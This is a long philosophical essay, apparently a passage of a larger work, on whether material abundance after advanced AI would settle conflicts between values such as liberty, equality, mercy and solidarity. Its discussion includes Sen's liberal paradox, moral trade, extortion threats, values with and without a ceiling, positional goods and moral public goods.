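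A critic in Dworkin's position could answer that only one of the standards is really fairness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that the right standard depends on the use. For a medical screening test that leads to a second examination, equal miss rates may matter most. For detention, the priority is that innocent people in both groups run the same risk. If every use had one right standard, the theorem would describe a conflict between measurements rather than goods. However, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that the people who build these programs must openly choose which ethical trade-off to make. Adding more standards would not remove the need to choose, since *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria can guarantee that a program is fair. It also shows that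 approximate fairness is possible.

Detention does seem to involve a choice between two goods. A defendant who would not have reoffended can reasonably complain that members of her group run four times the risk of wrongful detention. If the court evens out that risk by lowering the threshold for detaining the other group, a defendant in that group can complain that the court now detains people like him on weaker evidence, and both complaints rest on a valid idea of fairness.

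### Accounts that a good's own defenders accept

Someone can always end a conflict between two goods by redefining one of them. To settle whether the conflict was real, we need an account of each good that the people who care most about it would accept. By this test, Dworkin could rightly reject a definition of equality that rewards kidnappers, because egalitarians reject it too. But libertarians would reject his account of liberty, and an egalitarian like Cohen would reject Frankfurt's view that only having enough matters. No current account of liberty and equality removes the conflict and is accepted by both camps, except where the dispute is only about a decent minimum.

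People who have thought about mercy for a long time have also changed their definitions. According to Moloney (2017), in *The Mirror of Justice*, Anselm found that treating justice and mercy as opposites, as he first did, led to problems he could not solve. An earlier study by Moloney with the same title explains that Anselm later defined both in terms of right order. Murphy made a similar change. In a later essay, he treats mercy as a character trait that includes humility and an awareness of how much one owes to good luck, and concludes that it has "no inherent conflict" with punishment "properly understood". He is surely right that humble judges would prevent excessive sentences and cruel prison conditions. But those are also unjust, so preventing them needs no mercy in Geach's sense, and a humble judge would still have to decide whether to impose the sentence that a repentant man deserves.

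Tasioulas's account has a better claim to satisfy both sides. People who believe in deserved punishment can accept it because it leaves their idea of desert unchanged, and people who value mercy can accept it because it gives mercy a role of its own. On this account, mercy and justice do conflict, and wealth does not end the conflict. Agreement is still some way off, though, since Markosian finds that some people see perfect examples of mercy in cases that others don't consider mercy at all. If an AI ruled for everyone that mercy is only equity, it could truthfully claim that mercy and justice never conflict, but people who share Tasioulas's view would have lost something they value.

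## Whether a good realized in one place is realized enough

Separate places suit people who want to live a particular way among others who want the same. They may not be enough for a woman who wants two ways of life for herself, someone whose ideal needs a whole society to share it, or anyone who cares about what happens everywhere.

### Two goods in one life

Since Aristotle, philosophers have contrasted the contemplative life of study or prayer with the active life of politics and practical work. Suppose a woman wants to be a nun in a silent order and also a doctor who flies to earthquake zones. Either vocation would fill her fifty or so working years.

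A much longer life would give her time for both, but she could not devote all of it to each. The same is true of Raz's lives of action and contemplation.

Some goods are also available only at a certain time. A father who is offered a place on a twenty-year voyage to another star cannot postpone his daughter's childhood until he returns, even if he lives for a thousand years.

Copying would do more for him. If a machine could duplicate him, with all his memories and character, one copy could leave and the other could stay. The expedition would have its geologist and the girl would have her father, so nobody else would lose anything. That would be a great improvement, since much of the pain in such choices comes from other people's losses. But the limit on copying described earlier still applies, because neither copy would both raise the girl and see the star.

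Perhaps the two copies could later merge their memories, though nobody knows whether this is possible. A man who remembered both the voyage and the bedtime stories might feel that he had missed very little. This would work less well for the nun, because part of what she values is having given everything else up. She would remember both renouncing medicine and practising it, and she might not be able to regard the renunciation as real.

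Forethought raises another difficulty. The best experiences might be so alien that most people could not have them and remain themselves, much as a bat could not learn what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. People could then make room in the universe for those experiences, but only in the lives of other beings.

Conflicts within one life therefore survive abundance, but they do the least to support the pluralist's complaint about a single setter of values, since nobody has ever been able to live every good life. An AI would wrong the woman if it chose between the convent and the earthquakes for her, but it could easily leave that choice to her.

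### Goods that a whole society shares

Equality among fellow citizens is harder to realize in a separate place. Suppose half the people in a country earn 100 and half earn 10, and the rich all move to one town and the poor to another. Incomes within each town are now equal, although nobody's income has changed. Few egalitarians would think the country had become more equal. Many of them care about how people who share laws and institutions relate to one another, and the move only stops the rich and poor from sharing them.

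Small communities that pool their income face another problem, which is that their highest earners may leave. Suppose ten of a hundred members earn 200 each and the other ninety earn 80. Equal shares come to 92, but if the ten leave for somewhere they can keep what they earn, the others are left with 80 each. Abundance would help here. If machines did the work and the community owned the machines, losing its best surgeon would not reduce the remaining members' income. The community would still have to decide whether people who leave may take their share of the machines, and a generous rule could again leave those who stay with less.

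Solidarity is the readiness of people in a society to carry one another's burdens. Many who value it think it matters that these people did not choose each other. The young support the old and the healthy support the sick, including people they would never have picked as neighbours. A community that anyone can leave at any time for a more congenial one is more like a club. On the other hand, staying when one could leave is better evidence of solidarity than staying behind a closed border. Members of the Israeli kibbutzim, villages that held property in common, shared their incomes for decades although they were free to go. Both kinds of solidarity seem valuable, but if people can leave any community, only the voluntary kind can exist.

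A shared public religion is better suited to being realized in one place. Believers with their own territory can have their own calendar, law and public ceremonies, and nobody who dislikes these has to live there. The arrangement will become less stable as some of their children stop believing. It also satisfies only believers who are content to keep the faith among themselves. A missionary who thinks that every soul is in danger will still want to convert people elsewhere.

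More room can even make one social good harder to get. Some people value a city where many faiths live side by side and learn to tolerate each other, but some of the neighbours they need would rather live among people of their own faith. Scarce land keeps those neighbours in the city. If every group can have its own planet, they may leave, and the city would no longer be mixed.

A separate place is enough to realize a social good when everyone the good concerns wants it and can live there. An egalitarian may think that equality concerns all of humanity. Forethought notes that on some egalitarian views, making well-off people even better off can be bad because it increases inequality. Someone with that view would count the growth of a rich planet as a loss even if people on poorer planets never heard of it.

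### A book that everyone can have

The economist Amartya Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) contains the best-known proof that people's wishes about each other's lives can conflict with liberty. It sets a small amount of personal liberty against the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should prefer it too. Sen's example has two men and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes. To remove scarcity as a possible cause of the conflict, suppose that copies are free and unlimited, so that both men, one of them, or neither can read the book.

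The prude would most like neither man to read the book, then only himself, then only the lewd man, and he likes it least if both do. The lewd man would most like both to read it, then only the prude, then only himself, and he likes it least if neither does. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) reproduces G. A. Cohen's telling, in which the lewd man wants to corrupt the prude more than he wants to enjoy the book, and the prude thinks it less dangerous to read it himself than for the lewd man to read it.

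Numbers make the argument easier to follow, though only their order matters:

| Outcome | Value to the prude | Value to the lewd reader |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reads | 6 | −1 |
| Only the prude reads | 5 | 5 |
| Only the lewd reader reads | 0 | 0 |
| Both read | −1 | 6 |

Now suppose each man decides for himself whether to read the book. Whatever the lewd man does, the prude does better by not reading. He gets 6 instead of 5 if the lewd man doesn't read, and 0 instead of −1 if the lewd man does. Whatever the prude does, the lewd man does better by reading. He gets 0 instead of −1 if the prude doesn't read, and 6 instead of 5 if the prude does. So only the lewd man reads, and each gets 0. Both would prefer that only the prude read, which is worth 5 to each, but to reach that outcome each must give up the decision about his own reading.

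The conflict also appears if we try to rank the outcomes for society. Respecting the lewd man's liberty means ranking "only he reads" above "neither reads". Respecting the prude's liberty means ranking "neither reads" above "only the prude reads". The Pareto principle ranks "only the prude reads" above "only the lewd man reads", so the ranking is circular and no outcome is best. Sen proved that this is a general problem. If people may have any preferences, every rule that always follows unanimous preferences and lets at least two people each decide at least one matter will sometimes produce a circular ranking.

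Unlimited copies of the book do not help, because they only add the outcome in which both men read it, and this creates a second circle. The prude's liberty puts "only the lewd man reads" above "both read", the lewd man's liberty puts "both read" above "only the prude reads", and the Pareto principle puts "only the prude reads" above "only the lewd man reads". Distance does not help either, since each man cares who reads the book, not where. If the lewd man took the book to another galaxy, the prude could forget about it but would not have what he wanted.

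### Is the prude's wish worth counting?

Several critics think that Sen misdescribed liberty. Sugden counts himself and Nozick among them in his 1985 article *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*. In Nozick's version of the objection, rights let each person settle certain facts, such as what he reads, and society chooses among the possibilities that remain. The rights themselves do not rank outcomes for society. On this account there is no circle. The lewd man reads, the prude doesn't, and nobody has violated anyone's liberty.

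This seems right about liberty, but it does not show that abundance leaves room for everything people value, because the men still end up with an outcome they both rank below another.

The political philosopher Glen Newey, in *Glen Newey on Amartya Sen's The Idea of Justice*, argues that if liberalism excludes preferences about what other people do, then the conflict with liberalism comes from those preferences and not from the Pareto principle. Most people would be happy to ignore the prude. But an abolitionist's wish that nobody own another person also concerns the lives of people he will never meet, so a rule that excludes every such wish excludes his. Excluding the prude's wish but not the abolitionist's requires somebody to judge which is justified. The obvious reason to favour the abolitionist is that the reader wants to read and the slave does not want to be a slave. That is a good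 reason, but it is a judgement about the importance of consent.

Saari and Petron, in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, side with the people who have to put up with other people's choices. They say that a choice imposes a strong negative externality on someone if she prefers the rejected outcome to the chosen one and ranks another outcome between them. The prude likes "neither reads" best, then "only the prude reads", then "only the lewd man reads", so the lewd man's reading imposes a strong negative externality on the prude. Saari and Petron prove that everyone in a circle of this kind suffers at least one strong negative externality. They also prove that the circles disappear if people may decide a matter only when their choice imposes no strong negative externality on anybody else. They compare this rule to noise laws, which the police enforce only when somebody complains.

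Saari and Petron also discuss smoking in restaurants. Smoke harms only the people who breathe it, so a rich town could end that conflict by having separate restaurants for smokers and nonsmokers. Separation would not end the prude's complaint, because what bothers him is the thought of the other man reading the book. Saari and Petron's rule would take the decision away from both readers, because the lewd man's reading makes the prude much worse off, and the prude's refusal to read does the same to the lewd man. Many people would accept that rule for noise but not for what someone reads.

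The two men might make a deal in which the prude reads the book and the lewd man promises not to. Saari and Petron report that the economist Ben Fine recognised Sen's example in 1975 as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off than mutual restraint would. A contract can solve such a game, but somebody has to enforce it. Once the prude has read the book, the lewd man is better off reading it too, and catching him would require searching his house.

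Repeated dealings can enforce the deal without police. Suppose a new novel comes out every month, and each man keeps the deal as long as the other kept it the month before. A man who cheats gains 1 point that month, but the next month the other man retaliates, and the cheat gets −1 instead of 5. So he benefits from cheating only if he cares less than a sixth as much about next month as about this one. Saari and Petron prove that people in Sen's circles can always retaliate like this, though several of them may have to act together. Retaliation prevents cheating only if people deal with each other indefinitely and can find out what the others have done, and both conditions would be hard to meet for people who have moved to separate planets.

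Separate communities may describe the same act differently, one as worship and another as cruelty. According to the science blog Mapping Ignorance, some philosophers hoped that allowing for different perspectives would ease Sen's paradox, but the philosopher Hun Chung extended the theorem and proved that individual rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle. Sen himself suggested that liberty may ultimately depend on people learning to respect each other's personal choices. Wealth might give them more time to learn this, but it would not ensure that they do.

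### Worlds that are bad for each other

A reader of *Stratified Utopia* objected to dividing the universe between values. One person may think that wild nature is full of suffering, and another that life in an environment run entirely by AI is a kind of torture. Each thinks the other's ideal world makes the universe worse, so giving each a share satisfies neither.

The essay's author replied that such cases are rare. People who want to end the suffering of wild animals usually care about the total amount of suffering, so they should care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth. The author admitted having no good answer for somebody who would be satisfied only if there were no suffering on Earth. The reader was not persuaded and thought somebody would lose in any future, because some people do want to end wild suffering and others think nature has value in itself.

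Perhaps people could settle such demands through moral trade, since some of them look negotiable. Tomasik suggests that some nature lovers might accept lifelike robot animals that lose their capacity to suffer just before a predator eats them. He also imagines a robotics company whose training method makes its robots suffer. Campaigners want to ban the method, and after a long fight the legislature allows it only when the company can show an ethics committee a clear need. This greatly reduces the suffering while letting the company keep the method's most important uses.

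These bargains work because the parties do not want exactly opposite things. If the nature lovers cared only about the number of wild animals and their opponents cared only about reducing it, every gain for one side would be an equal loss for the other. A deal would then spare them the burden of a fight, but it could not give either side more than it could expect to win by fighting. Even in Tomasik's favourable example, described earlier, each side finishes at 60 out of 100.

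The result also depends on what demand the money has to satisfy. Someone who wants fewer slaves can pay to free some, but someone who demands that there be none has to persuade every slaveholder, and if this is known, the last one can ask for almost anything. In 1833 the British Parliament voted £20 million to compensate slave owners in its colonies, so even a demand this important can have a price. Abundance would make the payment easier for abolitionists, and cheap robots would remove the economic motive for slavery. But no number of machines would satisfy an owner who wants to dominate a real person, so he would have to be paid to give that up.

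Existing attempts at moral trade are not very encouraging. In 2008 the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that charities for and against gun control, or for and against abortion rights, spend much of their money cancelling each other out. They could agree to withhold equal sums and give them to a cause that both support, such as aid to poor countries. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that did this. He suggests that each side may be overconfident that its own money achieves more, and that people may donate partly to show which side they are on. Better AI advice could correct the overconfidence, but it would do less about the second motive, since giving to a cause both sides support is a poor way to show loyalty to one of them.

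### Threats

People who care about what happens everywhere are also easier to extort. Forethought imagines that Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and that Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources for purposes he thinks worthless. Whether he gives up the resources or refuses and the animals suffer, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. If he cared only about the animals on his own farm, the threat would have no effect on him.

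Greater wealth makes extortion worse in one respect. If Alice and Bob are both richer, Alice can threaten to build more farms and demand more from Bob. Forethought adds that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

How much damage threats would do depends on how a moral view adds up good and bad things. The satiable value described earlier is x/(x + 1) satisfied with x units of resources. Suppose the future contains a million units of good things and a thousand units of bad things that people created by carrying out threats. If a view subtracts the bad from the good first, 999,000 units are left and the view is more than 99.99 percent satisfied. If it instead limits the value of good things and the disvalue of bad things separately, the good things count for almost +1 and the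 bad things for about −0.999. The future as a whole is then worth close to nothing, even though only about a tenth of a percent of the resources went to bad things.

Forethought works through the main types of view to see which would regard the future as mostly great, meaning that it achieves most of the value it could have had, if people with different values traded with each other:

| Type of moral view | Some resources go to carrying out threats | Nobody carries out threats |
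|---|---|---|
| Value has a ceiling, good and bad are added together, and bad things do not weigh much more | Mostly great future likely | Within reach |
| The same, but bad things weigh much more | Unlikely | Within reach |
| Value has a ceiling, but good and bad are counted separately | Unlikely, and the future may be worth nothing or worse | Within reach |
| Value has no ceiling, and bad things do not weigh much more | Uncertain, and unlikely unless others can share its resources | Still unlikely |
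| Value has no ceiling, and bad things weigh much more | Unlikely | Still unlikely |

Threats therefore ruin the outcome for some of the views that separate places suited best. A satiable value needs only a small share of the universe, but if its supporters also care about bad things elsewhere, having their own share cannot protect them from threats. Forethought concludes that people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifice. This analysis is tentative, as Forethought has not studied threats in depth. Little has been published about them, partly because researchers worry that public discussion could make threats more likely.

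### Who keeps the borders

Preventing threats takes an authority that can see what happens inside every community and intervene. Nozick's framework already had a central authority to prevent invasions and protect the right to leave, but an authority that prevents threats would need to know far more. Distance makes its work harder. Tomasik asks what would stop a distant galaxy from destroying the inspectors sent to check whether it was keeping its promises. He thinks it might work better if every galaxy contained a balance of factions strong enough to restrain each other. That would be safer, but it gives up much of the separation that was supposed to let each faction live as it chose.

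The authority must also decide what to do about children. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* that the state could not make Amish parents, members of a Christian community that avoids much of modern life, send their children to school after the eighth grade. The parents believed that high school would draw the children away from the faith. Justice William Douglas, dissenting in part, objected that only one of the three children had told the courts what she wanted. Wealth could give every Amish child an excellent tutor and a home elsewhere at eighteen, but it would not settle whether the tutor should make the outside world sound attractive. A child needs such a description to choose freely, while parents who want to pass on a whole way of life need the tutor to withhold it. Even a second planet would not resolve this, because each child grows up in only one place.

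The right to leave may also be hardest to use for the people who need it most. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that girls are often least able to leave the groups that treat them worst, because the upbringing that harms them also leaves them without the education and confidence to go. Abundance would pay for a girl's journey and new home, but an authority that wanted her to be able to use them would have to interfere with her upbringing, perhaps against the wishes of everyone around her.

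Nozick thought that a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery. If the authority permits such a sale, it violates the demand that nobody anywhere be a slave, but if it forbids the sale, it overrides the choice of an adult who may have understood what he was doing. More resources would make these sales rarer, since desperate people would have other ways to live, but the authority would still need a rule for people who weren't desperate.

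These cases support the complaint that a framework of free exit is not neutral between values, because it ranks liberty first before any community has started. A society under such a framework can hold its property in common, but it has to let its members leave. A religious order that wants its vows to bind for life, or a nation that thinks every citizen owes it service, can therefore realize its ideal only in a reduced form.

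The ranking can be defended. A rule that lets people leave imposes much less than a rule that makes everyone live the same way, and most of us won't regret losing the power to hold people against their will. Pluralists can agree and still point out that someone chose the rule. An AI that ran the framework would be setting some values for everyone, even if they were few and good. It would also have to avoid setting too many. Forethought warns that under majority rule, a majority could ban things it doesn't especially value but a minority prizes. For example, a prudish majority could write its preferences into the universal rules alongside those of abolitionists.

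### What would settle it

Part of this dispute is about how many people care strongly about what happens in places they will never see. Researchers could investigate that now by asking people to choose between two futures. In one, their own community is as good as they can imagine, but a practice they hate continues on a distant planet. In the other, the practice exists nowhere, but their community is somewhat poorer. Varying the practice and how much poorer the community is would show which demands people would trade away and for how much. Researchers should also ask whether people would still care if they never found out about the distant planet, to separate wanting something not to happen from wanting not to hear about it.

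If most people would give up nearly all their universal demands in exchange for modest compensation, separate places could satisfy almost everyone, and a short list of universal rules would cover the rest. If large groups refused any offer and their demands conflicted, no division of the universe would satisfy them all. Stated choices are weak evidence about what people would accept in a world so different from ours, especially after long reflection with AI advisers. Surveys also can't show which demands deserve to win, since a prude might refuse as firmly as an abolitionist.

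The danger from threats depends on whether anyone could build a legal order that reliably prevents them and that all rivals would keep supporting. Forethought doubts that this is assured. If states that distrust each other built such an order, that would be some evidence that it can be done, though states today can watch each other far more easily than groups in different galaxies could.

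## Whether demands stop growing as resources grow

Even if nobody makes threats and every community stays in its own galaxy, wealth will end the competition for resources only if people's demands stop growing at some point. Two satiable values are both almost fully satisfied once there is enough for each, but this never happens with two linear values, for which twice the resources are always twice as good. If one group wants as much music in the universe as possible, another wants as much mathematics, and they divide the planets equally, each gets half of what it could have had, whether there are two planets or two trillion. With ten such groups, each would get a tenth.

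Both groups are far better off with a trillion planets than with one. But what each could gain by taking the other's share has also grown, from one planet to a trillion. The case for abundance therefore depends on how many people have demands like these, or would develop them once rich.

### Values with and without a ceiling

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) divides moral views into bounded ones, which put a ceiling on how good the world could be, and unbounded ones, which don't. Forethought thinks the most plausible unbounded views are linear, meaning that value grows in proportion to resources. It estimates that people could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and left the rest empty would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

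On linear views, how people use each galaxy also matters a great deal. Forethought thinks the best uses of resources are probably far better than most others, just as a few experiences seem far better than the rest. Bertrand Russell, for example, wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, though Forethought doubts that he really would have. If the best uses are that much better, a society designed to satisfy supporters of two different linear views will probably achieve little by either standard.

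Many people find linear views hard to accept. Someone who held one would give up a guaranteed wonderful future for everyone in our solar system for a 0.001 percent chance of a nearly perfect future across the universe, even if humanity would otherwise go extinct. Views that put a ceiling on value avoid this, but Forethought argues that they can still be linear in practice, depending on what the ceiling applies to.

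The satiable value described earlier, which is x/(x + 1) satisfied with x units, shows why. Suppose x counts all the good things in the universe and people can produce 100 units. If nobody else exists, producing only 50 would secure about 99 percent of the value that people could add. But if alien civilisations have already produced a million units, producing 50 would secure only 50.0025 percent of that value, because the curve is almost straight over the 100 units that people can add. The universe is probably much larger than the part we can observe, so people who put the ceiling on the value of the whole universe would bargain almost as if they had no ceiling.

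People who think value has a ceiling could instead apply it to the difference humanity makes, whatever aliens have done. Forethought considers this less natural. On such a view, one option can rank above another even though the second is at least as likely to reach every level of total goodness and more likely to reach some. If the view also counts good and bad things separately, terrible events around a single star out of 10²² could reduce the future's value by more than half.

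These arguments are about moral theories that can assign a number to any possible future, and few people hold a theory that precise. But they do show that someone who works one out may end up wanting far more resources than she expected.

### What people want once they are rich

A person with mostly ordinary wants may also need more and more resources. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the collection that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, models such a person as U = f(x) + y. Spending on herself, x, brings less and less additional satisfaction as it grows, while each extra dollar spent on some other good, y, is worth the same to her. She spends nearly everything on x while she is poor, but once she is rich, nearly all her extra money goes to y.

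Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives an example of how quickly a person's spending can shift from basics, such as food and shelter, to another good, y, as she gets richer. Suppose x dollars spent on basics bring her √x units of satisfaction, and each dollar spent on y brings 0.025 units. An extra dollar on basics then brings 1/(2√x) units, which falls to 0.025 when x reaches $400. She therefore spends her first $400 on basics and the rest on y. With $10,000 she spends $9,600 on y, and with $10 million she spends all but $400 on it, although her tastes have not changed.

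The second kind of spending may have nothing to do with morality. Forethought suggests that some people might want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000, or might collect galaxies as others collect coins. MacAskill estimates that the world's billionaires have about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. He adds that giving may be 20 to 50 percent of what they spend, because they reinvest most of their returns. It is hard to tell from these figures whether billionaires keep investing because they want more or because they have run out of things to buy.

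Trade would concentrate resources among people whose demands have no limit, as in the bargain that gave the majority the Milky Way and the utilitarians every other galaxy. If several groups had such demands, they would compete with one another for nearly everything.

The timing of a deal therefore matters. In Nash bargaining, a standard model, the parties choose the division that maximises the product of their gains. Forethought points out that if people with wants like those in MacAskill's formula bargained now, they might get most of what they want just by securing the goods that satisfy them quickly. Once very rich, they would already have those goods and would bargain only over the rest.

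### When people have what they all need

People today widely agree that health and wealth are good, but that agreement would settle much less once everyone had plenty of both. Hedonists think only pleasant experience makes a life go well, while some other philosophers think a good life is one in which people get what they prefer. With health and wealth secured, each group could begin to pursue what it values in itself.

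Forethought imagines that the hedonist's best life might come to resemble an unchanging state of bliss, in which a person has hardly any preferences left to satisfy. The other philosopher would see less and less value in each improvement, and might eventually think the life was getting worse. The two could have similar first priorities, beginning with curable diseases and extreme poverty. But their later goals would differ, and fully achieving one philosopher's goals might make it impossible to fully achieve the other's.

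More thought might not make people's moral views converge. Forethought compares moral views to people who set off from the same spot in different directions. They are still close after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Two people who both became classical utilitarians, and so agreed that only the total amount of happiness matters, could still disagree about which experiences are happiest and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently.

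People also agree today because disagreeing has bad consequences. The Mormon church in the United States practised polygamy until the federal government put heavy pressure on it, and in 1890 its president announced a revelation against new plural marriages. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A rich community with its own planet would have less reason to give way to its neighbours.

Different views of what is good don't by themselves cause a conflict over resources, since a planet of bliss and a planet of satisfied preferences can both exist. People who agree can also come into conflict. Forethought gives the example of two people who worship different gods. If each thinks that twice as much worship is always twice as good, they want the same planets because they agree about what matters most in life.

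### Wanting more than others have

Some demands keep growing because they depend on what other people have. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the British economist Fred Hirsch distinguished material goods, which growth can provide for everyone, from positional goods, which it cannot. A degree may help someone get a job because few other applicants have one. If everybody gets a degree, that person has to study for longer to keep the same advantage. Hirsch also counted things that crowding spoils, such as a quiet stretch of countryside, as positional goods. Abundance could reduce crowding if it opened up new places to live, but it could not make everyone the richest person in a group.

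In *Is more always better?*, Solnick and Hemenway (1998) studied how much people care about relative position by asking them to choose between imaginary worlds. Harvard Magazine reports that 257 staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health answered their 12 questions. In one world, respondents had twice as much of something as other people. In the other, they had twice as much as in the first world but less than everyone else. When the question was about income, 48 percent chose the world in which they were ahead, even though everyone, including them, would have been richer in the other.

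A comment on the blog Overcoming Bias quotes figures from a survey of the same design that asked about two levels of income:

| Choice | Own income | Others' income | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower incomes, ahead of others | $50,000 | $25,000 | 33% |
| Lower incomes, behind others | $100,000 | $200,000 | 67% |
| Higher incomes, ahead of others | $200,000 | $100,000 | 48% |
| Higher incomes, behind others | $400,000 | $800,000 | 51% |

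In both choices, the loss was half the respondent's possible income, but more people accepted it when incomes were high. This fits the idea that as people get richer, they turn to wants that are harder to satisfy, since someone who has $200,000 can more easily do without another $200,000.

Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, put similar questions to 1,552 people in Germany in December 2022. On income, people could choose €3,000 a month while others received €2,000, €4,000 while others received €6,000, or no preference. About 33 percent chose to be ahead on income, compared with 25 percent on leisure time and 16 percent on debt. Their children's IQ was the only topic on which more people chose to be ahead than to have more.

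On every item except debt, people who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose to be ahead, which is good evidence that the questions measure concern about rank. Behringer and colleagues also found signs that people satisfied with their income were more willing to give up some of it for a higher relative position. This link was statistically significant only when they controlled for several other attitudes at once, so it is weak support for the same idea.

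*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?*, a critical analysis of such surveys, argues that the answers depend on how the questions are structured and how much respondents know, and that people's actual choices show an interest in real rather than relative income. The warning is fair, because people give up no money when they answer a survey. Still, the surveys suggest that concern about rank is probably not rare, and even if only a large minority want to be ahead, they cannot all succeed.

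### What stays scarce

Korinek lists several things that would stay scarce after advanced AI, and they limit some kinds of demand much more than others. People have already responded to high land prices by building skyscrapers, and he thinks machines may eventually settle beyond the earth. Better technology should also make it easier to turn matter into energy and back, until matter, or the equivalent amount of energy, is the only physical resource nobody can make more of. Someone who wants a house and a garden would never notice that limit, but someone who wants as much as possible of anything would reach it however much technology improved.

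Korinek notes that people value owning an original work of art, such as the *Mona Lisa*, partly as a status symbol. A better copy would not satisfy a collector who wants what nobody else can have.

People may also want other people to do certain things for them, even if machines could do them better. Korinek's examples include therapists and childcare workers, whose sympathy may seem more authentic than a machine's, and footballers and ballet dancers, whom audiences admire because they are human. Many religions require humans to perform their rites. Korinek thinks some of this demand will fade, because people who insist on a human therapist will have to give up more and more quality as machines improve.

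Wealth does little to meet the demand that remains. If everybody in a town of a thousand wanted three full-time human attendants, the town could provide at most one each, even if everybody worked as an attendant. Bringing in more people would not help, because the newcomers would want attendants too. Rich people would also have little reason to take the job.

### Ordinary wants and status races

Defenders of abundance can reply that most ordinary wants are limited. A person can eat only so many meals and keep up with only so many friends. Forethought accepts that very few people today have values that would take a whole universe to satisfy. It also suspects that most people would not act on the conclusions of very long moral reflection. For example, someone buying her partner a birthday present might expect that, after countless years of ethical thought, she would no longer put her partner's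 interests above a stranger's, but she would probably buy the present anyway.

If people keep roughly the wants they have now, a small part of a very large economy could satisfy nearly all of them. This reply is good but incomplete, because under MacAskill's formula a person needs only one unlimited want to use up whatever she has left over. But the remaining conflict would be much less painful than today's, because nobody would be short of food, medicine or a home.

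People can also agree to limit contests for status. Suppose two rulers own 100 planets each, and either can use up 40 of them to build a monument. Each ruler values having the larger monument as much as 60 planets, and having a smaller one or none is as bad as losing 60. If only one builds, he ends up with the equivalent of 120 planets and his rival with 40. If both build, the monuments are the same size and each ruler has 60 planets left. Each is better off building whether or not the other does, so without an agreement both build, although both would prefer to keep their 100 planets. An enforceable ban would save them 80 planets in total. A heavy tax on monuments would have much the same effect.

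The ban stops the waste, but neither ruler gets to be ahead, which is what he wanted most. Having many different contests helps a little more, since one person can be the best gardener in a city and another the best chess player. But someone who wants to be the most admired person in the city will not be satisfied with being its best gardener.

### Paying for what everyone values

Even people with linear values can gain enormously if they value some of the same things. Forethought uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. A woman who wants poverty to end gets what she wants no matter who pays for it.

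In Forethought's main example, a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill either with simulations of themselves or with flourishing civilisations that all the owners value. Each owner values a galaxy of his own simulations at 1,000, a galaxy of the shared good at 1, and other people's simulations at nothing. He therefore gets 1,000 if everyone makes simulations and a million if everyone produces the shared good. The second outcome is a thousand times better by each owner's own standards, even though all of them are quite selfish.

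Hybrid goods cannot produce gains like this for linear values. When two people with linear values share their resources, each can at most double what they get. Multiplying everyone's result by a hundred would require a single use of resources that was almost ideal for a hundred different values.

Each owner would rather have the others produce the shared good. If one of them makes simulations while the other 999,999 produce it, he gets 1,000 from his own galaxy and 999,999 from theirs, slightly more than the million he gets by cooperating. According to Forethought, this problem is surprisingly hard to solve with voluntary contracts, even with help from superintelligent AI. An owner might even alter his own mind to stop valuing the shared good, so that he had no reason to contribute. Governments usually solve such problems with taxes.

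Forethought's other example shows why the distribution of power matters too. Ten billion people share $100 trillion, and every good costs $1 per unit. They have the wants described earlier, with simulations as the linear good, but each dollar anyone spends on a shared good also gives every person 5 × 10⁻¹² units of satisfaction.

| Arrangement | Basics | Own simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
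| One person owns everything | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Equal shares, no cooperation | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Equal shares, with cooperation | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

With cooperation, each dollar a person gives brings $10 billion to the shared good, because everyone else gives a dollar too. That is worth 0.05 to her, twice as much as a dollar spent on simulations. By the formula, each person's satisfaction rises from 260 units without cooperation to 505 with it. Since each person values her own simulations five billion times as much as the shared good, the deal would not be worth making with fewer than five billion people.

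Forethought also considers people who treat their own choices as evidence about what similar minds elsewhere in the universe will choose. They would be less tempted to leave contributing to others, because they would expect those others to do the same. People disagree about whether this reasoning is rational.

The gains from these deals are real, but they don't give every good a place. In the example with a million galaxies, an owner's ideal would be to fill all of them with his own simulations. The deal gives him a thousandth of that, which is a thousand times better than he could do alone and still very far from his ideal. Nobody produces any simulations at all. That may be no great loss, but Forethought also counts people living according to one's own culture among the goods that others may not value. If people valued their cultures in this way, each of them would prefer the deal, and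 the universe would have no room for any of those cultures. A pluralist could fairly call that a sacrifice. (If the value of each culture levelled off after a while, people would keep some of every culture and spend the rest on the shared good.)

People might also cooperate with only some of the others. Forethought imagines a world of 10 billion people in which a nationalist values each unit of benefit to his nation at 0.01 and each unit of benefit to everyone at 0.0001. If he cooperates with a billion fellow nationalists, he gets ten million in value for each unit he gives, compared with one million if he cooperates with everybody. He would choose his nation, so nations would be competing again. The deals also don't help people who share no values, and a large group might agree on something terrible, such as excessive punishment for wrongdoers.

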